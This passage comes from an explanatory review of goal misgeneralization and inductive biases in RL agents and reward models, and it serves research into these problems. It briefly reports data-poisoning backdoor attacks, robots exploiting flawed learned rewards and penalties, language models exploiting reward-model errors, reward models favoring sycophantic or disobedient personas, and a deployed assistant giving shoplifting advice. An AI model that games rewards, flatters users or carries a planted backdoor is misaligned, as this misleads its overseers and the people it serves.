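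Other results suggest that the absolute number matters more than the share. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included malicious documents meant to plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular trigger sets off. The attack needed nearly the same number of documents whether the training text had 6 billion tokens or 260 billion, and the researchers saw the same pattern in fine-tuning. In the August 2026 study of feature strength, the number of counterexamples also mattered more than their share.

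However, counterexamples may work differently from backdoors. Clean documents rarely contain the trigger, so training on them does little to weaken the backdoor. But a model is rewarded for following the competing rule on every ambiguous example, so adding more of these examples could strengthen that rule.

The threshold also depends on the model and the features. In Warstadt and colleagues' experiments, additional pretraining lowered it on the same tasks. In Cruz and colleagues' tasks, it depended on how easily GPT-2 could detect the intended feature compared with the competing one. No two studies in the table use both the same model and the same pair of features, so the table can't separate these effects from the effect of training set size.

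The kind of counterexample may also matter. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran a version of the corner maze in which the distinguishing training levels placed the cheese only within a small region around the corner, then tested agents with the cheese anywhere. Agents given ordinary training scored poorly for every size of region. Minimax-regret training helped in some cases, although even in the main experiments some agents trained this way failed at certain cheese positions.

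### An experiment that could give a general law

A useful law would predict the number of counterexamples a model needs from properties that a developer can measure beforehand. The first step is to vary the number of counterexamples and the size of the training set independently. Let *N* be the size of the training set and *n*\* the smallest number of counterexamples that makes the model follow the intended rule. A simple form to test is

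$$n^* = k\,N^{\,b}$$

A model switches at a fixed share of counterexamples, *k*, if *b* is 1, and at a fixed number of them if *b* is 0. Suppose a model needs 100 counterexamples among 10,000 examples. Among 100,000 examples, it would need 1,000 if *b* is 1, about 316 if *b* is 0.5, and still 100 if *b* is 0. Backdoor attacks have a *b* close to 0, but nobody has measured *b* for counterexamples across a wide range of training sets and model sizes.

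The second step is to find what determines *k*. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) offers a suitable design because it separates a feature's predictivity, or how well it indicates the right answer, from its availability, which is similar to extractability. Its experiments used artificial data to change one property while holding the other fixed. Nonlinear models were more biased toward shortcuts than linear ones, and the bias grew with depth.

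An experiment could combine three training-set sizes, six numbers of counterexamples, four gaps in availability and three model sizes. With 20 random seeds per combination, it would take 4,320 runs, about a quarter more than the 3,471 fine-tuning runs behind MSGS. Every combination would need the same definition of success, such as at least 90% accuracy on both ambiguous examples and counterexamples in at least half the seeds. Repeating part of the grid with longer training would show how much each threshold depends on when training stops.

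The law may also need to account for the order of training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 agents to reach objects of particular colors and shapes in mazes, some on one goal and others on two goals in sequence. Values from the first stage persisted after the second. When the two goals shared a feature, training on that feature in the first stage also reduced how much the agent came to value the new one. A model may therefore need more counterexamples to abandon a competing rule it has already learned than to avoid learning it in the first place, so the experiment should compare counterexamples mixed in from the start with the same number added later.

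Brown and Young also predict each agent's preferences from its training history. They simulate a few hidden variables that change during training in whatever direction earns more reward, then compare the predicted choices with the agent's actual choices in 276 test environments. The predictions were accurate even for kinds of training sequence they had not used to fit the model. But every level within a training stage had the same objects, so they did not vary the share of counterexamples. Adding that share to their simulation would give predicted thresholds to compare with the measured ones, first for new pairs of features in the same small models and then for a large pretrained model.

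## Which goals game-playing agents take from ambiguous levels

The number of counterexamples that removes a proxy goal doesn't explain why an agent learned that goal. If the coin is always at the far end of the level, an agent could earn full reward by learning to reach the coin, keep moving right, or head for the wall behind it. If agents choose among such goals consistently, a developer could predict the choice from the training levels. If the choice is random, two agents from the same training procedure could pursue different goals, and testing one would reveal little about the other.

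### Coins, cheese and keys

Langosco and colleagues ran their larger experiments in Procgen, a set of arcade-style games that generate new levels automatically. The agents saw only the screen image, and each trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. With so many levels, an agent can't succeed by memorizing routes and has to learn skills that work on new levels.

The researchers expected agents to learn proxy goals that are easier to learn than the intended goal, either because the proxy depends on simpler features or because the agent meets it more often than the reward. They compared this with evolution, which selected people for having descendants but left them more concerned with food and love.

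In the game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching the coin, which ends the level. During training the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. When the researchers placed the coin at random positions in test levels, the agent generally ignored it and ran skillfully to the right end.

They then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Randomizing 2% of levels greatly reduced how often agents ran past the coin, and randomizing more reduced it further. In the mazes of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, ordinary training sometimes needed a larger share, while minimax-regret training could work with a far smaller one.

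An agent that ignores the coin still touches it by accident in some levels. To measure this, the researchers calculated how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. Even the agents that had only seen coins at the end of the level touched them more often than that, so the coin may have weakly influenced them.

In Langosco and colleagues' version of the corner maze, the cheese was always in the upper right during training, and the mouse later went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers also trained agents with the cheese at varying positions in a region around the corner. Agents generalized better as the region grew, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. This surprised the researchers, because going to the corner was no longer a perfect way to earn the reward.

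In one version of the chest maze, training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the test levels, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed how many keys it was carrying.

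The agents' goals are more complex than these results suggest. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined one of the maze agents, which had trained with the cheese anywhere in the top right 5 × 5 squares. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of about 5,000 test mazes in which the path to the cheese and the path to the corner separate at some point.

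A statistical model correctly predicted which way the agent went in 82.4% of the mazes, using three distances (from the corner to the cheese, and from the fork to the cheese both in steps and in a straight line). The agent was more likely to go for cheese that was visually close, even when the researchers controlled for the length of the path. The findings were mostly consistent across more than a dozen other networks trained with the cheese in different regions.

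Mini and colleagues also found 11 channels in the network that track the position of the cheese. By changing one of the 32,768 numbers in that layer, they could often send the mouse to a place they chose. The network had therefore learned the intended goal as well as the proxy, much as Ahuja and colleagues' language models contained both a linear and a hierarchical rule.

### Two proxies in one agent

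Langosco and colleagues trained their agents with proximal policy optimization, which uses an actor to choose moves and a critic to estimate how much reward the agent can expect from its current situation. During training, the critic's estimates help determine which moves to reinforce.

To see what the critic had learned in CoinRun, the researchers compared its value estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

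In a modified version of the game, the agent could walk through the wall at the end. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an actor with the same goal should have stayed there or come back. Instead, the agent kept moving right through the wall all 114 times it got there. The actor had learned to move right and the critic to value the wall, although both had trained on the same rewards. An agent could therefore pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the right one.

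### Further cases

Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment with a different training algorithm and network, averaging over ten random seeds. Their agents also ran to the end of the level, so this preference is not specific to one algorithm. When the researchers placed the training coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level, the agents learned to find coins throughout the level.

In one game, agents gain a point for collecting an apple and lose a point for colliding with a monster. Shields protect against monsters but earn no points. Agents trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields in longer episodes after destroying all the monsters. Agents trained on 100-step episodes switched to apples.

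In another game, an agent earns reward for chopping trees, which grow back more slowly when few are left. While the agent was clumsy, chopping faster always earned more reward. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly all the trees and earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. The agent's own improvement, not an outside change to the environment, made chopping as fast as possible a different goal from earning the most reward.

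A third example involved no reinforcement learning. The researchers gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, ten example dialogues in which the model asks for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluates an expression. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, Gopher asked "What's 6?" before answering. It had apparently learned to ask at least one question first.

InstructGPT, an early assistant from OpenAI, may be a case of this in a deployed system. It gave detailed advice on shoplifting. Its training may have consisted mostly of harmless questions, where an informative answer is also a harmless one. But the developers had told raters to put helpfulness first, so the raters may have rewarded advice like this. In that case the cause would be faulty feedback, as with the language models that learned to cheat on coding tests.

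Shah and colleagues write that goal misgeneralization only identifies the goals an agent could learn. The one it learns depends on its inductive biases and on random effects such as the starting weights. They chose many of their examples to show the problem, so the examples reveal little about how common it is.

### Color, shape and the random seed

In CoinRun and the cheese maze, the proxy was a position. Langosco and colleagues also tested a choice between two visual features, color and shape. They trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it mazes containing a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, not counting those in which the red line blocked the way.

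*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) investigates why, using more than 1,000 trained agents. It first identifies a problem with the original test: the game shrinks each image from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the agent sees it. In a sample of 100 levels, the line disappeared in about half and the gem in only about 20%. An agent can't choose a red line it can't see, so the 89% is weak evidence of a preference for color.

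They simplified the game to 5 × 5 mazes with redrawn objects in pure colors. They also removed dead ends, so that an agent never had to walk over one object to reach the other. A training run then took 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train 100 agents that differed only in their random seeds. They tested every agent on the same 1,000 levels.

The agents were still competent, since a trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object and a random one took about 96. An agent heading for one object stepped on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so choosing an object 80% of the time counted as a full preference.

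Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most agents strongly preferred the gem, as in the original experiment. When the line was green, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. When the line was blue, some agents could no longer play the game well.

The explanation is that a computer stores an image as red, green and blue channels, and yellow is a mixture of red and green.

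| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Yellow gem (test) | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Red line (test) | 255 | 0 | 0 |
| Green line (test) | 0 | 255 | 0 |
| Blue line (test) | 0 | 0 | 255 |

During training, an agent can find the yellow line through either the red or the green color channel, and its reward favors neither. If the agent uses the green channel, it can't detect the red line in one test, so it goes to the yellow gem instead. Likewise, an agent that uses the red channel goes to the gem in the test where the line is green. Ramanauskas and Şimşek concluded that the apparent preference for color or shape comes mostly from this arbitrary choice of channel.

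The original mazes have textured backgrounds whose colors are spread unevenly across the color channels, which may explain why the red and green lines gave different results. On black backgrounds, the two tests gave much more similar results. When agents had to choose between a red line and a green line, about as many preferred red as green.

If the green channel explains the preference, agents that prefer green lines to red lines should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. Many did, but the first preference accounted for only 56% of the variation in the second. The green channel also can't explain every choice, because a green line and a yellow gem are equally bright in it. An agent that uses only this channel and still prefers the line must be responding to its shape. One agent preferred a green line to a red line and a red line to a yellow gem, which suggests that it had learned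 both color and shape.

Some preferences were very rare. The researchers trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three channels, and again changed only the seed. Just one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining skilled at the game. If about one agent in 500 behaves this way, a developer who trained 100 agents would have an 18% chance of seeing even one.

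### Agents that learn one goal and then another

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained each agent on a single goal, while Brown and Young trained many of their maze agents on two in sequence. An agent earns 1 point for reaching the goal object, such as a red cross, and loses 0.1 for every other step in the 8 × 8 maze.

The goals were 12 objects, one for each combination of three colors (red, blue and black) and four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring). The researchers trained one agent on each object, then trained copies of each agent on a second goal, one of the eight red or black objects. They left out blue second goals because red and blue each occupy one image channel, so the results would have mirrored those for red. This gave 108 agents, including the original 12. Another 190 trained with a distractor, a second object that gives no reward, in some or all of their mazes.

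The researchers then tested every agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including some in green and in two shapes that had never been goals. They ran 100 episodes per pair and recorded how often the agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither.

Training had never required the agents to choose between two unfamiliar objects, so their choices could have been erratic. To test this, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, much as the August 2026 study did for text features. They fitted the scores to three quarters of an agent's pairs and used them to predict its choices in the rest. The predictions named the preferred object in 89.73% of cases, excluding pairs in which the agent chose both objects about equally often, so the agents had fairly consistent preferences. This doesn't show that training history can predict those preferences, because the scores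 come from the same agent's other choices.

Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than color. An agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red objects, for example, but one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. The cross was the strongest feature. Black was the weakest of those used as goals, probably because the maze walls are also black.

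An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still valued blue objects and diamonds. When two goals shared a feature, that feature gained value, and the new feature gained less than it otherwise would have. For example, after training on red crosses, an agent that had already learned to pursue another red object valued crosses much less than an agent trained on red crosses from the start. Reversing the order of the two goals could therefore change the agent's final preferences. The researchers saw no strong effect of order when the goals had no feature in common.

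### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young's simulation method, latent policy gradients, uses ten hidden variables, **w**, in place of the 4.8 million weights of the agent's network.

The method describes each object by a list φ of ten features (four colors and six shapes), with a 1 for each feature the object has and a 0 for the others. A table of numbers called the saliency matrix, *S*, sets how strongly the hidden numbers affect each feature. The value of an object is

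$$v = \phi \cdot S\mathbf{w}$$

The predicted probability Π that the agent reaches an object that is alone in the maze is *e*ᵛ/(1 + *e*ᵛ), where *v* is the object's value. With two objects, the predicted probabilities of reaching *A*, reaching *B* and reaching neither are proportional to *e* raised to the value of *A*, *e* raised to the value of *B*, and 1.

To simulate a training stage, the method changes **w** in 100 small steps, each in the direction that most increases

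$$J = \Pi + \tau\,h(\Pi)$$

Here *h* is the entropy of the outcome, which is highest when the agent reaches the goal half the time. τ sets the weight on the entropy, and so how far the simulated agent falls short of reaching the goal every time. The second stage starts from the first stage's final values of **w**.

Finally, the researchers compared the predicted choices with the real ones and adjusted *S*, τ and the starting value of **w** to reduce the error. Together these contain 57 numbers, which all 298 agents share.

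In the simulation, early goals persist because training stops raising the value of the goal object once it reaches 1/τ. The fitted τ is 0.698, so the value stops at 1.43, which corresponds to reaching the goal 81% of the time. In a simplified version of the method that ignores interactions between features and starts every value at zero, each feature of the goal receives a share of the increase in proportion to its strength. The fitted strengths are 8.9 for crosses, 6.1 each for plusses and rings, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 1.6 for black.

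For a red cross, the increase of 1.43 is split between red and cross in the ratio 4.5 to 8.9. For a red diamond, red gets the larger share. If the agent then trains on a red cross, red already has a value of 0.81, so red and cross divide only the remaining 0.63.

| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Red diamond | 0.81 | 0 | 0.63 |
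| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.02 | 0.42 | 0.63 |

Suppose both agents that trained on the red cross must choose between a blue cross and a red plus. The agent that trained only on the red cross is predicted to go to the blue cross 50% of the time and to the red plus 31% of the time. For the agent that trained on the red diamond first, the predictions are 29% and 52%, so it prefers a different object even though its final goal was the same. Brown and Young note that a 1972 model of conditioning in animals makes similar predictions, such as that an animal learns little about a new signal when a familiar one already predicts the reward.

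### How well the predictions hold for new kinds of training

To test the method on kinds of training it hadn't seen, the researchers fitted it only to agents with one training stage and predicted the choices of agents with two. They also fitted it only to agents trained without distractors and predicted the choices of agents trained with them. The table shows the average prediction error (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for a perfect prediction) for the full method and three simpler ones.

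| Method | Fitted to all agents | One stage, tested on two | No distractors, tested on distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Same, but ignoring the order of the stages | 0.153 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Same, but using only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

The method had about half the error of guessing when it predicted two-stage agents from one-stage agents, and it did slightly better for distractors. Predictions that used only the last stage were much worse, so an agent's earlier training matters. The order of the stages made little difference on average, although it matters for goals that share a feature.

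Even when Brown and Young fitted a separate value for each agent and feature, 2,980 numbers in all, the error was still 0.125. Taking that as the lowest achievable error, the 57 shared numbers gave about 89% of the possible improvement over guessing. The remaining error could come from the simplicity of the method or from differences between random seeds. Brown and Young can't separate these causes because they trained each agent with only one seed. But the method doesn't account for seeds, so it could hardly have predicted so well if seeds had affected these agents as strongly as they affected Ramanauskas and Şimşek's.

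The new kinds of training used the same mazes, network and object features as the old ones. The method estimates the strength of each feature from the agents' choices, so it can't predict how an agent will respond to a feature missing from the data used for those estimates. It also doesn't explain why crosses affect the agents' choices more than diamonds do.

### Why the studies disagree on color and shape

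Langosco and colleagues found a preference for color, Ramanauskas and Şimşek found preferences that changed with the random seed, and Brown and Young found that shape usually matters more. Their experiments differed in several ways at once.

| | Langosco and colleagues | Ramanauskas and Şimşek | Brown and Young |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in training | Yellow line | Yellow, red or white line | Red, blue or black object in four shapes |
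| Channels in which the goal's color appears | Two | Two, one or three | One, or none for black |
| Image size in pixels | 64 × 64 | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 |
| Maze size in squares | 3 × 3 to 25 × 25 | 5 × 5 | 8 × 8 |
| Convolutional layers in the network | 15 | 15 | 3 |

Part of the disagreement is probably due to how many pixels each object covered. In the largest of the original mazes, a visible object covered only one to four pixels, too few to show its shape clearly. In Brown and Young's mazes, each object has a square of 16 × 16 pixels, which gives an agent much more information about shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's smaller mazes fall in between, with about 13 × 13 pixels per square.

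The number of color channels a goal appears in may also matter, though it can't be the whole explanation. A yellow goal appears in two channels that are equally useful to an agent, so the random seed can decide which one it relies on, whereas a red or blue goal appears in only one. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to find a red line on a black background and expected them to behave consistently, because the line appears in a single channel. But when offered a yellow line and a red gem, about half the agents pursued the line and half the gem, which the researchers could not explain.

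Brown and Young attribute their agents' preference for shape to the convolutional network, which processes an image in small overlapping patches, and cite earlier research that found the same bias in image classifiers. But all three studies used convolutional networks, so that design alone can't explain the difference. The networks differed in depth and other details, which could matter.

Asking whether agents prefer color or shape may also be too general. In Brown and Young's fitted strengths, red and blue are weaker than crosses, plusses and rings but stronger than diamonds. Langosco and colleagues might have found a preference for shape if they had used a cross instead of a line. Measuring the strength of each feature, as the August 2026 study of text classifiers did, may be more useful.

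### Testing whether preferences carry over

An experiment could settle this by training agents on the same goals while varying the network and the image format separately. It could use Brown and Young's 12 goal objects, their three-layer network and the 15-layer one, and three formats. The first would be ordinary color images. In the second, every color would be a mixture of two channels, so that each goal offers the same kind of choice that yellow does. The third would replace the image with grids, one for each color and one for each shape, so that the agent could read both equally easily.

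If the format causes the preference, the ranking of features should change between formats but stay similar between networks. If the network's design causes it, the reverse should hold. The grids could still add their own bias, as the extra dish grids did in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments.

Latent policy gradients would allow a stricter test than comparing rankings. Researchers could fit the saliency matrix to agents from one combination of network and format, then use it to predict the choices of agents from another. An error near 0.15 would mean the preferences carry over, while an error near 0.37 would be no better than guessing.

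With 20 seeds for each goal in each of the six combinations, the experiment would need 1,440 agents. At Ramanauskas and Şimşek's 40 minutes per run, training them would take 960 hours on a graphics processor, about as long as 24 runs in the original maze. Twenty seeds would distinguish a steady preference from an even split, since the standard error of a proportion would be at most 11 percentage points. But a set of 20 would have only about a 4% chance of including an agent as unusual as the one in 512 that preferred the white gem.

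## Which reading of ambiguous feedback reward models learn

Researchers made the training levels in the maze experiments ambiguous on purpose, but human feedback is ambiguous without anyone planning it. When people compare two answers from a language model, the one they prefer usually follows the instruction better. It is often also longer, agrees more with the user and sounds more like a pleasant, helpful person. A reward model trained on such comparisons could learn to reward any of these qualities, and developers then train language models to score well under whichever rule it learned.

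Most reward models learn through the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a gap between two scores into odds just as the feature strengths of text classifiers did. It gives every answer a score *r* and sets the probability that raters prefer answer *A* to answer *B* at

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible.

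A reward model may score long wrong answers above short correct ones because raters often preferred the long wrong answers. In that case, the feedback was biased and the model learned that bias from it. But if raters never compared the two, the feedback was ambiguous, and only then does the model's mistake reveal an inductive bias.

### The GENIES testbed

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) studied ambiguous feedback with mostly reliable labels in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*. They trained reward models on one kind of comparison and tested them on another. They built 69 pairs of training and test sets, which they call distribution shifts, in eight categories. Most test comparisons set a clearly good answer against a clearly bad one. ChatGPT wrote some or all of the answers in most datasets. An undergraduate who checked samples from seven datasets agreed with the labels 93.8% of the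 time on average.

Their main model was LLaMA-30B, a language model with 30 billion parameters. They replaced its last layer with one that outputs a single score, then fine-tuned it with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights.

Six of the eight categories make the test very different from the training, for example by moving from Python programming to US history or from easy problems to hard ones. The other two test for particular mistakes. In one of these sets, the task is to name, without capital letters, an animal that barks, but according to the prompt the responder would receive $100 for using capitals. In another, the better answer is always the shorter one in training and always the longer one in the test.

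Raw accuracy can mislead, because a model may fail on a test that it couldn't have passed after any training. Clymer and colleagues therefore define two measures:

$$\text{elicitation}=\frac{S}{T},\qquad \text{differential elicitation}=\frac{S-Z}{T}$$

*S* is the reward model's accuracy on the test after training only on the other kind of comparison. *T* is an estimate of what the model is capable of, taken as the best result from any method after fine-tuning on up to 650 examples like those in the test. *Z* is the accuracy of a baseline that needs no fine-tuning and always picks the answer with lower perplexity, meaning the one that is more predictable to the original language model.

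The reward models did well on the large shifts. After training on Python comparisons, LLaMA-30B was 84% accurate on US history, an elicitation of 87%, though one table caption in the paper gives the accuracy as 90%. Training on easy visual puzzles gave 75% accuracy on much harder ones. Results on the probing sets did not fit the explanation these scores might suggest, that the model had learned to judge whether an answer follows the instruction.

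| Training comparisons | Test | Accuracy (*S*) | Baseline (*Z*) | Capability (*T*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Giving a wrong answer when the instruction asks for one | 42% | 18% | 95% |
| Python | Avoiding common misconceptions | 59% | 41% | 94% |
| Visual puzzles | Trick questions that people often get wrong | 13% | 37% | 100% |
| Visual puzzles | Avoiding one kind of sycophancy | 94% | 52% | 97% |
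| Math | Obeying despite an offered reward for disobeying | 46% | 48% | 92% |

In the first row, the elicitation is 0.42/0.95, or about 45%, and the differential elicitation is (0.42 − 0.18)/0.95, or about 25%. The model trained on puzzles preferred the mistaken, human-like answer on most trick questions, but it almost always avoided sycophancy.

Clymer and colleagues concluded that reward models favor personas that resemble internet text, such as a person who wants the $100. But the models' scores on the reward-offer test are closer to guessing than to a steady preference for disobedience. The trick questions are better evidence for a human-like persona.

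A preference for lower-perplexity text could explain the pattern, since people on the internet rarely turn down money or give wrong answers on request. Across the 69 shifts, the reward model's accuracy had a correlation of 0.7 with the perplexity baseline's. LLaMA-30B agreed with the baseline on 70% of test comparisons and with the correct labels on 66%.

The training comparisons might have taught the model to prefer predictable answers, because the baseline was right on 78% of them for the large shifts and 67% for the probing ones. If so, models whose training data fit this shortcut better should have made more of the same mistakes as the baseline, but the relation was weak (0.2). Clymer and colleagues also trained models on comparisons where the more predictable answer was usually the worse one. A model that had learned about predictability should then have preferred unpredictable answers,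 but the correlation with predictability disappeared instead of reversing. They suspect, on evidence they describe as weak, that features common in pretraining text are more noticeable to the model, as the candidate view would suggest.

Larger models were more accurate on the large shifts but, on average, no more accurate on the probing shifts. They also repeated more of the baseline's mistakes.

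### Attempts to control the choice

Clymer and colleagues selected 15 shifts on which ordinary fine-tuning had worked badly and tried seven tuning methods on them. The most successful, Mass Mean Shift, does not change the model's weights. It averages the model's internal activations for good answers and for bad ones, takes the difference between the two averages as a direction, and picks whichever answer lies farther along it.

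Mass Mean Shift, the best method, achieved an average differential elicitation of 12%, a quarter of the maximum of about 48%. Fine-tuning with LoRA achieved 4%. Mass Mean Shift was near or below chance on 6 of the 15 shifts. When the instruction asked for a wrong answer, for example, its differential elicitation was −8%, while random guessing would have scored 36%. Guessing can score above zero because differential elicitation is measured against a baseline that is often worse than guessing.

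In the length test, the fine-tuned model scored 0%, while guessing would have scored 52%. It had learned to prefer shorter responses, although the training comparisons were equally consistent with preferring better ones. Mass Mean Shift scored 63%, only slightly above chance.

Clymer and colleagues also mixed a few test comparisons into the training data. On most shifts, 6 among 650 completely changed the outcome. On the length test, the model still preferred short answers when 10% of its training comparisons contradicted that rule. It fit the training data almost perfectly, so it may have memorized the exceptions. In the studies of counterexample thresholds, many language tasks needed less than 10% counterexamples to change the rule the model learned, so the preference for short answers was unusually hard to override.

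### The argument from analogy

Developers most need a reward model's judgment on answers that people can't check, where nobody can measure its accuracy. Clymer and colleagues propose measuring accuracy on distribution shifts where people can check the answers. A researcher trains the model on the easier data, uses labels for the harder data only for scoring, and looks for methods that make the model generalize as intended. They argue that a method that works across many such shifts is more likely to work where the stakes are higher, and compare this to testing aircraft parts in wind tunnels before flight.

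The benchmark's rules are meant to keep it similar to the problem real developers face. A method may see only one test example at a time, because developers won't have matched sets of good and bad answers to sort into groups. The rules also restrict generating extra training data, because that data could remove the ambiguity that makes a distribution shift hard.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a model can do well on all the tasks in their benchmark by imitating human judgment. A method that gets models to imitate a careful person would therefore pass the benchmark, but it could still fail on questions where careful people are wrong. They suggest testing on tasks where models already outperform people, such as predicting the next word of a text.

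The paper's results also raise the objection that success on some shifts is a poor guide to success on others. The reward model trained on Python did well on history and badly on requests for wrong answers, and no tuning method was best on every shift. The argument therefore works only if the toy shifts contain the same kind of confusion as the real case, and a developer can't confirm that without checking the real case. Aircraft engineers have equations that relate a model in a wind tunnel to a plane in flight, but nobody has an equivalent for reward models.

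Small models can help predict how somewhat larger ones will handle the same shifts. Accuracies on the 69 shifts correlated at 0.90 between the 7- and 30-billion-parameter LLaMA models, and at 0.95 between the 13- and 30-billion-parameter ones. The benchmark may be more useful for rejecting methods than for approving them, because a method that can't separate correctness from length on simple questions is unlikely to separate them on questions nobody can check.

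Training a language model against a reward model favors answers that score well, so the language model tends to find answers that the reward model overrates. A reward model that is accurate on average may still have errors that the language model can exploit.

### What optimization does to a slightly wrong reward

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) tests reward learning on three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. A known reward function labeled every comparison, so biased feedback can't explain the errors in the main experiments. The reward models trained on 52,326 comparisons, and the robots then trained on either the learned reward or the true one.

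| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Robot's success with learned reward | Robot's success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The robots did optimize the learned reward. The robot that failed the reaching task scored 45.0 under that reward, while the one that succeeded scored 3.4.

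In the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front in most training attempts. The reward model learned to use the signed difference between the spoon's position and the mouth's, when it should have used the distance. The two are equal in front of the face, and both fall to 0 at the mouth. Five centimeters past the mouth, the distance is 5 but the signed difference is −5, so the reward model gives that position a higher reward than the mouth. The robot learned to move the spoon toward the back of the person's head.

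The reaching robot folded its arm and spun. Fast joint movement was slightly correlated with reward in the training data, and spinning produced speeds far beyond any in those data. Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speed greatly improved the result. This didn't help the feeding robot, because position is a relevant input that the reward model had used incorrectly.

Other changes also made the learned rewards worse. When the reward model couldn't observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and its success rate fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. A robot trained on the true reward with the same information missing succeeded 99.0% of the time. Random label errors left test accuracy high but made the robots perform much worse. A reward model with a validation accuracy of 99.5% led to worse behavior than one with 98.5%. Tien and colleagues also tried penalizing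 the robot for leaving the range of the training data, but it exploited the penalty too and did even worse.

The scratching robot succeeded much more often once the researchers gave the reward model an input directly indicating whether the robot had scratched. The model's earlier inputs already contained enough information to infer this, but it hadn't learned to do so. We would expect this if models learn whichever feature is easiest to detect.

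### Length, lists and jargon in real preference data

Comparisons from real people can be both biased and ambiguous. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined four reward models trained on a widely used preference dataset. They studied length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, a language model rewrote answers to increase it, then rewrote them again to remove it, so that both versions had been rewritten. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

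Across the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. On average, a feature's presence correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' preferences and −0.12 with people's. Bharadwaj and colleagues checked 2,500 of the training comparisons to see whether their labels explained the difference.

The reward models seem to have learned their preference for lists from raters. When only one of two answers had a list, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time. The reward models chose the list version in 89.5% of the rewritten pairs, but the new judges also tended to prefer lists and disagreed with the reward models on only about 15% of pairs.

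Jargon is harder to classify. Raters had chosen the answer with jargon only 54.4% of the time when just one answer had it, yet the reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the rewritten pairs. This disagreement doesn't establish a strong inductive bias, because a reward model that learned the raters' slight preference exactly would score jargon higher by ln(0.544/0.456), or about 0.18. If two answers differed only in jargon, nothing would offset that lead, and the model would prefer the jargon version every time. Bharadwaj and colleagues counted which version scored higher but not by how much, so we can't tell from their figures whether the models copied a small preference faithfully or greatly exaggerated it.

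Vagueness is the clearest candidate for ambiguous feedback. It correlated with raters' choices in the training data about as strongly as with people's choices on the rewritten pairs, but the reward models favored vague answers much more than people did. Natural answers also differ in many ways, so a vague answer in the training data may have won for another reason, such as covering more points.

The researchers then retrained the reward models with added counterexamples, in which the preferred answer lacked the feature and the rejected one had it. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The researchers attribute these increases to overcorrection, since the reward models had not favored lists or sycophancy more than people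 did.

Developers often don't know which competing rules to look for. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that pairs two answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Because neither answer is relevant to the new question, training on these pairs discourages the model from scoring one higher for its length or formatting. The method also adds pairs in which a language model has improved or worsened one quality of an answer, such as its factual accuracy. The resulting reward models gained up to 5.4% in average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test. However, a language model chooses which qualities count, so any bias in its choice enters the new data.

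### How agreement grows during training

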